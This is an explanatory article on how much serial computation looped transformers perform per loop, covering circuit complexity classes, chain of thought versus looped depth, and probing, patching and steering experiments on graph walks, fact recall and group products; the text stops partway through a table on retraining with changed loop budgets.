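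The large number of states does not cause the problem by itself. Rule 90 is a similar recipe with just as many possible states, but sixteen of its updates combine into a rule as simple as the original. In one update, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. After sixteen updates, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells sixteen places to its left and right was 1 at the start.

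Rule 110 on a row of 256 cells is technically a finite automaton with 2²⁵⁶ states, so the theorem of Liu, Ash and colleagues covers it too. But the transformer would need a width of about 2²⁵⁶. A useful theory therefore has to describe how depth and size grow together when the state grows with the input.

### From constant depth to serial problems

Complexity theorists study this question with Boolean circuits, networks of simple gates that compute on bits. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of its longest chain of gates.

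Circuit size needs a limit, because with enough gates a circuit can store the answer for every possible input in a lookup table. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) notes that such a table gives any function of n inputs a circuit of depth n, at a size exponential in n. The classes below allow only polynomial size, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Some of them use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

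| Class | Circuits allowed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | Constant depth, with majority gates | Coin flips; reorderings of four objects |
| NC¹ | Depth proportional to log n, with two-input gates | Reorderings of five objects; Boolean formulas |
| TC¹ | Depth proportional to log n, with majority gates | Directed reachability; edit distance between strings |
| NC | Depth up to any fixed power of log n | Evaluating a circuit of depth (log n)² |
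| P | Polynomial size, with no further limit on depth | Evaluating a circuit of any depth |

Each class contains those above it, and each example is listed under the smallest of these classes known to contain it.

Coin flips don't need doubling. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so an attention layer can average the inputs to count the 1s, and the feed-forward part can determine whether the count is odd. Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that constant depth is enough for every solvable automaton. A group is solvable if one can build it up in layers from groups in which order doesn't matter. The 24 reorderings of four objects form a solvable group, but the 120 reorderings of five do not.

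The proof uses a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes to break a solvable automaton into two kinds of component. Each component is either a counter that runs through a fixed cycle of values or a memory cell that inputs can overwrite, and one transformer layer can simulate either kind. The number of components that must work in sequence depends on the automaton, not on the length of the input. However, the general construction is very wide, and the bound on its width grows doubly exponentially with the number of states.

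For five objects, the best known depth is logarithmic. In 1986 David Barrington showed that the running-product problem for this group is complete for NC¹, which means that every problem in NC¹ can be translated into it with very little computation. A constant-depth solution would therefore solve all of NC¹ at constant depth. So no transformer with fixed depth, polynomial width and ordinary precision can track these products at every length unless TC⁰ = NC¹. Zhang and colleagues train models on both groups. The serial algorithm takes the same number of multiplications for each, but a constant-depth shortcut is known only for four objects.

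Evaluating Boolean formulas, such as (a AND b) OR NOT c, is also complete for NC¹. Circuits of logarithmic depth can evaluate even a formula with brackets nested a thousand levels deep, although the obvious method works outward from the innermost pair, one level at a time.

Unlike a formula, a circuit can use an intermediate result more than once, and this seems to remove the shortcut. The circuit value problem is to find a circuit's output, given a description of the circuit and its input bits. Richard Ladner showed in 1975 that this problem is P-complete, so every problem solvable in polynomial time can be translated into it. If low-depth circuits could solve it, every such problem would have a fast parallel solution and NC would equal P, which most theorists believe is false.

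The containments in the table are proved, but the separations between TC⁰ and NC¹ and between NC and P are still conjectures. A related separation was proved in the early 1980s. Constant-depth circuits of polynomial size cannot compute parity, the coin-flip problem, using only AND, OR and NOT gates, but they can if majority gates are also allowed.

The many AI-generated proofs of 2026 have not closed these gaps. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of results by an internal OpenAI model, includes a proof that randomness adds no power to computations with logarithmic memory, but no separation of TC⁰ from NC¹ or of NC from P. The separation of VP from VNP, which Lance Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers, not Boolean circuits. Lower bounds for Boolean circuits remain weak. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly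 Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the first lower bound above linear size for a problem of its kind appeared in November, and it was only n times a power of log n.

### What "inherently serial" means

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside NC. They argue that extra width cannot make up for missing depth on such problems. They propose four kinds: predicting cellular automata such as Rule 110, simulating many interacting bodies, planning sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions.

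The evidence that a problem cannot be shortened varies in strength. Researchers have proved P-completeness for many cellular automata, and colliding billiard balls can in principle carry out any computation. The argument for mathematical questions relies more on their resemblance to circuits. In a school word problem, for example, the solver computes each quantity from earlier ones. But if the solution uses each quantity only once, it is equivalent to a formula, which can be shortened.

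The definition also concerns the worst case. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel algorithm may solve most instances that occur in practice, and that an approximate answer may be easier to compute than an exact one.

Even for an inherently serial problem, a model can pack several steps into each loop. The 512-entry table for Rule 110 covers four updates in one lookup, so a model that had learned it could use a quarter as many loops. If NC differs from P, a model of polynomial size cannot reduce the depth of a P-complete problem to a power of log n. This limit is weaker than "no shortcuts", the phrase that Liu, Preechakul and colleagues use for Rule 110.

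Repeating a network does not guarantee serial depth either. Diffusion models generate an image by running the same network many times to remove noise. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues proved that if each run has constant depth and the output has a fixed size, even an unlimited number of runs solves only problems in TC⁰. This is because the runs converge on a target, and a constant number of them already comes close enough. The theorem depends on this convergence, which diffusion training aims for. It does not cover looped transformers, and they list repeated layers among the methods that can solve serial problems.

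### Loops follow depth, written steps follow size

Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, extend their earlier result that the loops a computation needs follow the depth of its graph, and the written steps its size. The two numbers differ in this expression:

(3 + 5) × (9 − 2) + (8 ÷ 4) × (1 + 6)

It contains seven operations. Four of them need only the input numbers, and give 8, 7, 2 and 7. The two multiplications then give 56 and 14, and the last addition gives 70. A chain of thought that writes down one result at a time takes seven steps. A looped transformer that computes each level at once takes three loops, because the longest chain of dependent operations is three. (The formal definition of size also counts the eight input numbers.)

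The looped model needs fewer iterations, but its number of parameters can grow in proportion to the size of the graph. A chain of thought can use the same small network for every operation. The theory also allows a different looped model for each input length, so it doesn't guarantee that one set of weights works at all lengths.

Xu and Sato show that with a number of loops proportional to log n, looped transformers of polynomial width and logarithmic precision solve exactly the problems in the circuit class TC¹. With (log n)² loops they solve exactly those in TC², and so on. A chain of thought with equally many steps stays at least one class lower. This is because, as Xu and Sato explain in the earlier version of their paper, there are only polynomially many possible texts of about log n tokens, so a circuit can examine all of them in parallel at constant depth. Loops are strictly more powerful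 here only if TC⁰ differs from TC¹, which is again a conjecture.

A model that reasons in a written chain of thought can choose tokens at random, so it can estimate how many solutions a problem has by repeated trials. If a further conjecture about randomised algorithms holds, chain of thought can approximately solve some counting problems this way that deterministic loops cannot.

The experiments, on small synthetic tasks, broadly agree with the theory. On running products of 64 elements from a non-solvable group, a looped model scored 0.8 percent with four loops and 100 percent with six. Chain-of-thought models scored 0.8 percent with 16 written steps and needed 32 to reach 100 percent. On arithmetic expressions, the looped model scored 99.4 percent with four loops, compared with 82.5 percent for chain of thought with 64 written steps. On edit distance, the looped model scored lower, with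 90.7 percent after eight loops compared with 94.8 percent after 64 written steps.

These figures do not compare equal amounts of computation, since each loop recomputes the whole sequence and each written step adds one token. Xu and Sato argue that a loop and a written step take comparable time on modern hardware. Unlike the looped models, the chain-of-thought models learned from the written steps of serial algorithms, so the number of steps they needed partly reflects the algorithm they were taught.

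### Eight steps of which algorithm?

Even a graph's depth describes only one way of solving a problem. For example, a calculation might start with a digit x and apply these operations in order, keeping only the last digit after each: add 3, multiply by 7, add 4, multiply by 3, add 6, multiply by 9, add 1, multiply by 7. Starting from 4, the results are 7, 9, 3, 9, 5, 5, 6 and 2. The graph of this calculation is a chain of eight operations, so its size and depth are both eight.

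But every operation has the form ax + b, and so does any combination of them, so neighbouring operations can be joined. Keeping only the last digit of each number, the first round gives 7x + 1, 3x + 2, 9x + 4 and 7x + 7. The second gives x + 5 and 3x + 5, and the third gives 3x. Since 3 × 4 = 12, the last digit is again 2. The serial method takes eight steps, while joining takes three rounds. Anyone who has worked out the combined rule beforehand needs only one multiplication.

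The term "eight-step problem" has a definite meaning only if we specify the algorithm that takes eight steps. The number of steps in a person's solution is a property of that solution, not of the problem. A problem's own depth can be defined as the minimum depth of any polynomial-size circuit that solves it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this definition to whole neural networks. Finding this minimum is generally intractable, so in practice researchers exhibit one circuit, which shows only that the problem's depth is no greater than that circuit's.

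A model solved 64-element products in six loops, but this does not show that it took about ten steps per loop. Dividing 64 by six assumes that the model followed the serial algorithm, which it may not have done.

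## Do trained models take several steps in one loop?

Researchers have to examine the hidden state before and after a particular loop to find out what it did, because an average number of steps per loop doesn't show this. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly with small models that follow edges in a graph. Most of these models visit the nodes in order, but many cover two or three in a single loop.

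### The same depth divided three ways

Sesodia and colleagues trained three looped models on their 16-node cycles. One loops a block of two layers 16 times, one loops four layers eight times, and one loops eight layers four times, so each runs 32 layers in total. On an eight-hop question, the first model has twice as many loops as hops, the second has the same number, and the third has half as many.

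Training began with single hops and gradually added longer walks, up to 15 hops. The researchers trained each model with five random seeds, and at least four of the five runs solved the task at every length. They then took the runs that answered at least 95 percent of eight-hop questions correctly and trained probes on the state at the position just before the answer.

With 16 loops, two of the three seeds examined advanced about one hop per loop, reached the answer by loop 12, and made no further hops. With eight loops, all three seeds made roughly one hop per loop and finished by loop 8. With four loops, one hop per loop would have covered only half the walk. Both seeds examined made several hops within single loops and reached the answer in the fourth.

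However, the eight-loop model needed about two loops for its first hop and later made two hops in one loop. Sesodia and colleagues probed one of its seeds after every layer on four-hop questions. The four nodes became readable at layer 8 (the end of loop 2), layer 11, and layers 15 and 16 (both in loop 4). They don't explain the slow start. The model may have to join the pieces of each edge before any lookup can work, since the two ends are separate tokens and a node number above 9 takes two tokens.

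The third seed with 16 loops reached the answer by loop 10 and got 99 percent of eight-hop questions right, but linear probes could not read hops 2 to 7 at any loop. On four-hop questions, the probes for the two middle nodes beat their shuffled controls by only 33 and 30 percentage points, compared with 96 points in another seed of the same design. This seed may store the intermediate nodes in a form that a linear probe reads poorly, or it may reach the answer without computing each of them.

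A model could also take the shorter way around the cycle, since four steps backward lead to the same node as twelve hops forward. In the one 16-loop seed tested, the model made all twelve forward hops. The probes clearly read every node of that walk, whereas the three intermediate nodes of the backward route stayed well below the threshold.

The three designs differ much less in layers than in loops. Eight hops took about 24 layers in the 16-loop model and at most 32 in the other two. The four-loop model covers more hops per loop, but each of its loops has four times as many layers as one in the 16-loop model. The comparison shows that progress per loop varies between designs. It doesn't show that a given block covers more hops per loop when it runs fewer times, because the block size changed along with the number of loops.

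An unlooped model can take several hops within a few layers. A model with 32 distinct layers never solved the task at the learning rate used for the looped models, but at a lower rate it solved the task in four of five seeds. In one of those successful runs, on four-hop questions, no node beyond the start was readable in the first 25 layers, and then all four became readable between layers 26 and 30. At that pace, an eight-layer block could easily fit several hops.

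### Transplanting a half-finished walk

Readable nodes might be by-products that the model never uses. To check, Sesodia and colleagues ran the eight-loop model on pairs of six-hop questions about the same cycle, with different start nodes. After a chosen loop, they copied the state from one run (the donor) into the other (the receiver) at the position before the answer and at the answer's first digit, then let the remaining loops run.

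In two of the three main seeds, the receiver gave the donor's answer every time if the copy came after loop 2 or later. The receiver's prompt still named its own start node, so the later loops must have continued from the copied state without going back to the prompt. In the third seed, the receiver gave the donor's answer every time only if the copy came after loop 6 or later. One of two further seeds gave the donor's answer 97 percent of the time when the copy came after loop 2. The other, which was unreliable even without patching, gave it between 46 and 70 percent of the time.

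A harder version of the test used a donor with a different cycle and the same start node. If the copied state means only "at node 9, three hops to go", the receiver should finish the donor's walk by making the last three hops from node 9 along its own edges. The receiver gave the resulting node more often than the guessing rate of about 6 percent in only one of five seeds, where the share peaked at 19 percent. No seed of the 16-loop model exceeded the guessing rate.

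The copied state evidently records progress along the walk, but it is not simply a pointer to the current node that works on any graph. It may also hold information about the donor's cycle, or the later loops may be unable to process a state formed on another graph. The first test could not detect either problem because both prompts listed the same edges.

### Identical training, different speeds

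Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, kept the block at two layers and varied only the number of loops. Their models follow up to eight hops, and training supervised only the answer after the last loop. They report on twelve models with eight loops and five with six. After every loop, they applied the output layer and recorded which position on the route it gave most often over 5,120 eight-hop questions on ten-node cycles. The table shows how far that position advanced in each loop from the second on. It has no entry for the first loop because the starting readouts were tied.

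| Loops | Models | Nodes advanced in each loop from loop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 of 12 | 1 every time |
| 8 | 2 of 12 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| 8 | 1 of 12 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 8 | 1 of 12 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 7, 0, 0 |
| 6 | 3 of 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 |
| 6 | 1 of 5 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| 6 | 1 of 5 | 2, 8, 0, 7, 1 |

The other three eight-loop models were also irregular or had ties. The positions form a cycle of ten, so an advance of eight may be a move of two backward. The figures also show only the most common answer over all questions, so they don't describe every walk.

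A model that follows one hop per loop can complete eight hops in eight loops, but only five of the twelve models kept to that pace throughout. Two others moved two nodes per loop, finished in loop 5 and held the answer for the remaining loops. All the models differ only in their random seed. The loop budget also affects the speed, as Zhang and colleagues found for running products, but here it doesn't determine the speed on its own.

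The models that move two nodes per loop also start slowly. Their four moves cover eight nodes, so the output layer must still have given the start node after the first loop.

### Making the same loop move one node or two

If the same weights can move one node in one loop and two in another, the difference must come from the state entering the loop. Wu and colleagues tested this on the six-loop model in the table that advances by 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. They let it answer eight-hop questions and then ran a seventh loop. Without any intervention, the extra loop advanced the answer by one node in 48.2 percent of cases.

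They next inserted a learned linear map J before the extra loop, keeping the block F frozen:

h(7) = F(J(h(6)))

J transforms each position's vector separately, so it cannot look up an edge, and the frozen block has to do that. The researchers trained one version of J to make the extra loop move one hop past the answer and another to make it move two. On graphs not used to train the model or either version of J, the loop reached the target in 99.6 percent of cases with the first version and 98.2 percent with the second. One loop with fixed weights can therefore make either move, depending on the state it receives.

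To find out how the choice takes effect, Wu and colleagues ran the one-hop and two-hop versions on the same input and swapped the second layer's attention patterns, the weights a(i,j), between them. Each run kept its own values, which the weights mix. With two-hop patterns, the one-hop run gave the two-hop answer in 65.9 percent of cases, up from 0.1 percent. The opposite swap raised one-hop answers from 0.5 to 78.5 percent. These figures are averages over three models, which the researchers selected because they mix both speeds. The patterns determine much of the choice, but the swaps fail often enough that other parts of the state must contribute.

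The maps also work poorly when used repeatedly. In the main model, two one-hop maps in a row reached the correct node in 93.6 percent of cases, but a third lowered accuracy to about 56 percent. After eight uses of mixed one-hop and two-hop maps, accuracy was about 10 percent, no better than guessing among ten nodes. The maps were trained on states that the model produced normally, and repeated steering probably pushes the state away from these.

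In the other six-loop models, how well steering works depends on what the model already does. Three of them naturally advance two nodes per loop. In these, applying two consecutive two-hop maps succeeded in 98, 85 and 92 percent of cases, but applying two consecutive one-hop maps succeeded in only 23, 18 and 20 percent. In the model with the sequence 2, 8, 0, 7, 1, two-hop maps succeeded in only 29 percent of cases and one-hop maps in 83 percent.

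A controlled comparison by Wu and colleagues points the same way. They trained five pairs of eight-loop models from identical starting weights. One model in each pair learned only from the final answer, and the other also had to output the correct node after every loop. One-hop maps worked in 66.5 percent of cases for the answer-only models and 100 percent for the others, while two-hop maps worked in 50.5 percent for the answer-only models and 13.2 percent for the others. Training a model to show one hop per loop made the one-hop move easier to select and the two-hop move harder. Applying a map seems to select among moves the block has learned, although a different kind of intervention might uncover others.

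### Recalling facts instead of reading edges

The best evidence for one hop per loop comes from a task that uses facts stored in the model's weights. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song, and then that his spouse is Yoko Ono. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) used an artificial version of this task with 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts. The researchers trained a four-layer block looped twice and read its states with the logit lens. Once the model had learned to combine facts, the intermediate entity became readable at an earlier layer than the final answer. Patching showed that the state at the first relation's position influenced the answer throughout the first loop.

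In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same order in their own two-hop model. The intermediate entity was available before the second loop began, but the model still combined unfamiliar facts imperfectly.

Working this way makes sense when a model recalls facts, because each fact is stored in particular layers. By the time a model has recalled John Lennon, it may have passed the layers that store who his spouse was, and an ordinary transformer cannot go back to them. Kohli and colleagues saw this failure in an unlooped model with eight layers, which could find the intermediate entity but could not complete the second hop when training had never used the facts in combination. A second loop runs the state through the same layers again.

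We can infer little about longer chains from two hops in two loops, but Kohli and colleagues also trained models on longer chains. They used 200 entities and ten relations, and added longer chains only after the model reached 95 percent accuracy on the current length. The model learned chains of up to 13 hops with six loops and up to 16 with eight. If the models really followed the chains, they averaged at least two hops per loop on the longest ones, yet Sesodia and colleagues list this work among the sources of the idea that one loop performs one step.

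An earlier version of the experiment did not meet that condition. Models trained on up to 40 hops seemed able to follow chains of 80, but patching showed that the last few relations in the prompt nearly determined the answer, so the models had learned to ignore most of the chain. Kohli and colleagues rebuilt the graph so that no relation led from two different entities to the same one, which means every relation in the chain now affects the answer.

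In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) examined the released long-chain models. Their probes read the intermediate entities in chain order. In the models with six loops, each additional loop extended the longest solvable chain by two or three hops.

They also did a more precise transplant than the one on 16-node cycles. On ten-hop chains, they replaced only the part of the state that identified the current entity, at a single position, with the corresponding part from a donor chain that had a different start but the same remaining relations. When they did this before loop 2, 3 or 4, the probes read each of the next two entities of the donor chain in 81 to 98 percent of cases after one more loop of four layers. The probes read the third entity in 31 to 71 percent of cases, and the result for the fourth barely changed.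 This is the most direct evidence that a single loop can advance a walk by several hops.

When the transplanted state came from a prompt that had reached the same entity by a different route, the model still gave the original answer in more than 99.5 percent of cases. The state therefore seems to contain the current entity and little about how the model got there. This is closer to a clean pointer than anything Sesodia and colleagues found, but the tests differ. Here both prompts draw on the same facts in the weights, so the model never has to continue from a transplanted state on an unfamiliar graph. The result also comes from only one trained model.

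Several other differences limit the comparison between the two tasks. The cycle task's prompt lists all the edges, and the same kind of hop repeats until a count runs out, whereas the recall task's prompt names a relation for each hop, which gives the model a separate position for each intermediate entity. Sesodia and colleagues also extended their walks on a fixed schedule. The 95 percent rule instead lengthens chains until the model can no longer solve them, which pushes the model to fit as many hops as it can into its loops.

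A model may do less than one step per loop when it has more loops than the task needs. Massoli and colleagues trained an eight-loop model with an 11-layer block to recall single facts about 100,000 invented people. The information about each fact became nearly fully readable only after almost seven loops. When they trained matched models to answer after every loop, with a separate readout for each loop, a single loop was enough. The first model's training did not favor finishing early, because only the last output counted.

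A designer can also impose one hop per loop. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, restricts attention so that information can cross only one edge at a time. On questions of up to eight hops, the model stays accurate whenever it runs at least as many loops as there are hops. This diagonal accuracy pattern follows from the restriction, so it doesn't show whether unrestricted models also learn to take one hop per loop.

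### Does a pretrained model do the same?

Wu and colleagues repeated their steering test on Ouro-2.6B, which runs 48 layers four times. They wrote stories in which ten people pass a letter around and asked the model who holds it after a given number of passes. They lightly fine-tuned the model on one to four passes, then froze it and trained a linear map, applied before loops 2, 3 and 4, on one to eight passes. On 256 eight-pass questions, the model got none right without the map and 251 right with it.

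Eight passes in four loops would average two per loop. But the map was trained on eight-pass questions, so the experiment shows what frozen loops can do with help, not how Ouro reasons by itself. Wu and colleagues also copied only the attention patterns of 16 heads in the last loop from a steered run into an unsteered one. This produced 248 correct answers, while patterns from an unrelated story produced none. Because the copied patterns come from the last loop, they may only point to where the answer appears in the text, after the steered run has found it.

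Another of their tests, which needed no steering, used a list of 24 words made up of pairs of opposites, such as hot and cold. Each step removes the first adjacent pair of opposites and closes the gap, which can bring a new pair together. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro to name the pair removed at any of the first four steps, supervising only the output of the fourth loop. By the third loop, the model already answered 255 of 256 questions correctly, including 63 of 64 about the fourth removal. A second copy, trained to name one removal after each loop, did so. The same pretrained weights therefore led to different schedules depending on the fine-tuning.

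Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, tested Ouro without fine-tuning. Their prompts list which person has which box and which box contains which colour, then ask for the colour in one person's box, which takes two lookups. After one loop, Ouro-2.6B ranked the correct colour first among four candidates in 65.3 percent of cases and Ouro-1.4B in 58.3 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. After three loops, accuracy was 99.5 and 93.8 percent, respectively.

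One loop is therefore often, but not always, enough for two hops. When it fails, the main problem is the queries at the answer position. Mu and Wang took questions that the model got wrong after loop 1 but right after loop 3. They reran loop 1 with the answer position's queries from loop 3 and left the earlier positions unchanged. The larger model then answered 96.9 percent of these questions correctly, and the smaller one 89.8 percent. With queries from other questions, accuracy was barely above chance.

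The effect was much weaker on natural two-hop questions. The same replacement corrected 33.6 percent of the larger model's errors, compared with 19.4 percent when the queries came from unrelated questions, and it had almost no effect on the smaller model. Evidence that a pretrained model moves through identifiable steps still comes mostly from synthetic text.

### Packing is not doubling

A block can make several hops per loop without using a parallel algorithm that doubles the distance covered in each loop. Suppose an eight-layer block finds node 4 in its second layer, uses node 4 to find node 2 in its fifth, and uses node 2 to find node 6 in its eighth. It has made three hops in one loop, but each lookup after the first needs the result of the previous one. This is packing, a serial walk that fits inside the block. With doubling, the block would join two stretches of the route before a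 serial walk would have reached the second.

A serial walk with one lookup per layer can make at most as many hops per loop as the block has layers. The clearest results from trained models all stay within that limit.

| Model | Layers per loop | Hops per loop |
|---|---|---|
| Sesodia and colleagues, eight loops | 4 | About 1, sometimes 2 |
| Sesodia and colleagues, four loops | 8 | 2 on average |
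| Wu and colleagues, regular graph walks | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Kohli and colleagues, six loops | 4 | 2 or 3 |
| Wu and colleagues, steered Ouro-2.6B | 48 | 2 on average |

The two-layer models that advance two nodes per loop are at the limit, taking one hop per layer. All of these figures can be explained without a parallel shortcut.

The two methods also progress differently, since a packing model adds roughly the same number of hops in every loop and a doubling model adds more each time. They can look alike over short walks. On ten-hop chains, the probes of Massoli and colleagues could typically decode hops up to 1, 3, 5 and 8 after the first four loops, and doubling would give 1, 2, 4 and 8. The difference is clearer on longer chains. Doubling from a single hop would reach 32 hops by the sixth loop, whereas the six-loop models could solve chains of 13, gaining two or three hops per loop. At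 three hops per loop, a walk of a thousand hops would take more than 300 loops, while doubling from one hop in the first loop would take eleven.

In one of the eight-loop models trained by Wu and colleagues, the readout stays within one node of the start for five loops, then jumps seven nodes in the sixth, although the block has only two layers. This pattern does not fit a simple serial walk. Pointer doubling with binary digits could produce it, because eight is 1000 in binary and the current position would not move until the last digit was processed. But a serial walk could also produce it if the output layer could not read the intermediate nodes, and Wu and colleagues did not test which explanation is correct.

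The same question remains open for the 16-loop seed whose middle hops the probes could not read, because Sesodia and colleagues probed only the position just before the answer. If the model used pointer doubling, the lengthening pointers would be at other positions, among the edges in the prompt, where these probes could not detect them.

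## What decides how many steps a loop takes?

On graph walks, models with the same block and the same loop budget can still take different numbers of steps per loop. The number follows a more regular pattern when the task is to compute running products of group elements. Zhang and colleagues trained about 170 small looped models, mostly on this task, and found that a model usually takes the fewest steps per loop that let it finish within its training loop budget.

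### A frontier that moves at constant speed

These models have about 1.6 to 25 million parameters and a block of two or four layers. They see the whole sequence from the start. Zhang and colleagues apply the logit lens after each loop and count how many running products are correct before the first error. They call the end of this correct stretch the computation frontier. The frontier speed, v, is the number of positions the frontier advances per loop.

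Within one model, v stays nearly constant across sequence lengths. Corrupting an early position's state damages only the products that the frontier has not yet reached, so the frontier reflects real dependence between positions.

The budget law relates this speed to the training length n and the number of training loops T:

v ≈ n / T

Suppose a model trains on sequences of n = 32 elements with a budget of n/2 = 16 loops, so it has to solve two positions per loop. Loop 1 produces p₁ and p₂. Loop 2 continues from p₂ to p₃ = p₂ ∘ g₃ and p₄ = p₃ ∘ g₄, and loop 16 produces p₃₁ and p₃₂. If we stop the model after ten loops, positions 1 to 20 are correct and the last twelve are mostly wrong. With a budget of 2n, the same sequence gets 64 loops, so one new product every two loops is enough.

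Small two-layer models trained on the 24 reorderings of four objects matched these predictions closely.

| Loops for n elements | Models | Speed needed | Median v | Range of v | Solved at length 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 4 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.51–0.52 | 55% |
| n | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 98% |
| n/2 | 4 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.93–2.13 | 19% |
| n/4 | 2 | 4 | 4.00 | 3.60–4.00 | 0% |

Across 23 models and eight budgets, the best fit is v ∝ (n/T)^(0.98 ± 0.04), where an exponent of 1 would mean that v is exactly proportional to n/T.

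The last column gives results for sequences twice as long as any in training, run with 2.5 times as many loops as the budget would allow. The fast models mostly failed on these sequences, so their speed does not mean they learned a solution that works at any length.

A speed of four is surprising for a block of two layers, because a serial method that does one multiplication per layer would advance only two positions per loop. The block must do some of the work ahead of the frontier, for example by combining neighbouring elements into short segments before the running product reaches them. Zhang and colleagues do not report how it does this. Segments of a fixed length would give the constant speed observed, whereas ever longer segments would make the frontier accelerate.

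### Where speed and budget part

The law holds only within limits that depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues write the fuller version as

v ≈ clip(n/T, v_free, v_max),

which means that v equals n/T unless that value falls below a floor, v_free, or above a ceiling, v_max.

On parity, the coin-flip puzzle, the models never ran slower than about 1 to 1.5 positions per loop, however many loops they had. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to coin flips being so easy to combine that attention can cover more than one position as easily as one. When these models have more loops than they need, they finish early and hold their answers for the remaining loops.

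The ceiling appears with the group A₅, the 60 reorderings of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The models reached speeds of 0.48, 1.00 and 1.90 when the budget required 0.5, 1 and 2, but only about 2.5 when it required 4. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the amount of computation the group operation takes. A table of all products of two elements has 3,600 entries for A₅, compared with 576 for the reorderings of four objects.

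The size of the table is not the only factor. Addition modulo 60, as on the minute hand of a clock, also has a table of 3,600 entries, but the order of the elements doesn't matter. Models trained on this task followed the law when they had plenty of loops, but stopped forming a frontier when the loop budget was tight.

Graph walks depart from the law in another way. Two of the twelve eight-loop models that Wu and colleagues trained moved two hops per loop, twice as fast as an eight-hop walk required. Two differences from Zhang and colleagues' training might leave the speed less determined. Wu and colleagues always ran eight loops, whether the walk had one hop or eight, so the required speed varied between 1/8 and 1 hop per loop. They also supervised only the final node, not every intermediate result.

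The 16-loop model of Sesodia and colleagues also moved about one hop per loop on eight-hop questions, although half a hop would have been enough. But its training included 15-hop walks, which require 15/16 of a hop per loop if the model always walks forward. The model may therefore have learned this speed from the hardest training questions and may use it on easier ones too.

### When the number of loops grows only as log n

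The most informative test gave models too few loops for a slow serial solution but enough for an associative scan. Zhang and colleagues set

T = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 3,

and randomly varied this by one loop during training. The table compares what this budget allows with what the two algorithms need.

| Length n | Loops available | Speed needed | Loops at v = 2 | Loops for a scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 2 | 2 |
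| 8 | 6 | 1.3 | 4 | 3 |
| 16 | 7 | 2.3 | 8 | 4 |
| 32 | 8 | 4.0 | 16 | 5 |
| 64 | 9 | 7.1 | 32 | 6 |

The last column assumes one round of the scan per loop, in which case a scan would finish every length with three loops to spare.

The trained models did not learn a parallel shortcut. Sixteen small models trained on the reorderings of four objects learned a serial frontier that advanced a median of 2.00 steps per loop, with a range of 1.86 to 2.42. Four models with larger, four-layer blocks had a median of 2.73. In each model, the frontier advanced at a steady rate instead of accelerating.

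At length 32, which was part of training, a frontier that moves two positions per loop covers only half the sequence in eight loops. So the small models got only 69 percent of positions right with eight loops, but 97 percent with 16. Their learned procedure could finish the task, but eight loops were too few. Accuracy fell to 78 percent at 48 loops, so extra loops can also make answers worse.

The small block could go faster, since models of the same size reached v = 4 when the budget was n/4 at every length. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the lower speed is a compromise between short sequences, which need less than one position per loop, and long ones, which need four. A single speed near the middle matches neither need exactly.

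The logarithmic formula gives nine loops for a sequence of 48 elements, but a frontier that advances two elements per loop (v = 2) needs 24. Zhang and colleagues found that stopping after about n/v loops, with v estimated on training lengths, gave nearly the best accuracy achieved at any loop count.

The difference is larger on a public parity benchmark, where models train on 32 bits and are tested on 512. The logarithmic budget allows 12 loops at 512 bits, so a model that worked through the bits in order would have to process about 43 per loop. No model with this budget got a complete sequence right at 64 bits or beyond. With a budget of n loops, two of four models solved nearly all 128-bit sequences, but these also failed at 256.

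A scan requires each position to find another one at a set distance. Most of the models had no explicit information about position, which might have prevented them from running a scan. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained versions with learned position vectors, and these also developed a serial frontier. The vectors make positions distinguishable, but a model still has to learn how to find the right distance in each loop. The small size of the block does not rule out a scan, since the construction by Saunshi and colleagues needs only one layer per loop.

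Training on short sequences first may have favoured the serial solution. Zhang and colleagues began with sequences of up to four elements, then raised the limit to 8, 16 and 32. At length four, the model has five loops, so it can solve one position at a time. By the time longer sequences make this too slow, the model already has a serial procedure that it can speed up. The experiments do not separate this effect from the effect of weight sharing.

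A serial frontier also appears when the model chooses its own number of loops. Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, trained one-layer looped models to add two numbers written with the lowest digit first. At each position, the model learned a probability of stopping after each loop, and a term in the training objective favoured stopping early. The correct digits became readable from the lowest upward, and the number of loops grew roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

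Addition has a parallel shortcut too. Each pair of digits produces a carry, blocks one or passes one on, and any run of pairs also has one of these three effects, so a parallel scan can combine them. Ibrahimli and colleagues used a training objective that favored using fewer loops, but their model still learned to work through the digits in order. They inferred this from reading the model's states and did not intervene to test which states the answer depends on.

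### Changing the budget after training

If the budget determines the speed, changing a trained model's budget should change its speed. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training finished models for another 14,000 steps with a different loop formula.

| Group | Change of budget | Models that succeeded | v before | v after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorderings of four objects | n to logarithmic | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
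| Reorderings of four objects | Logarithmic to n | 4 of 4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
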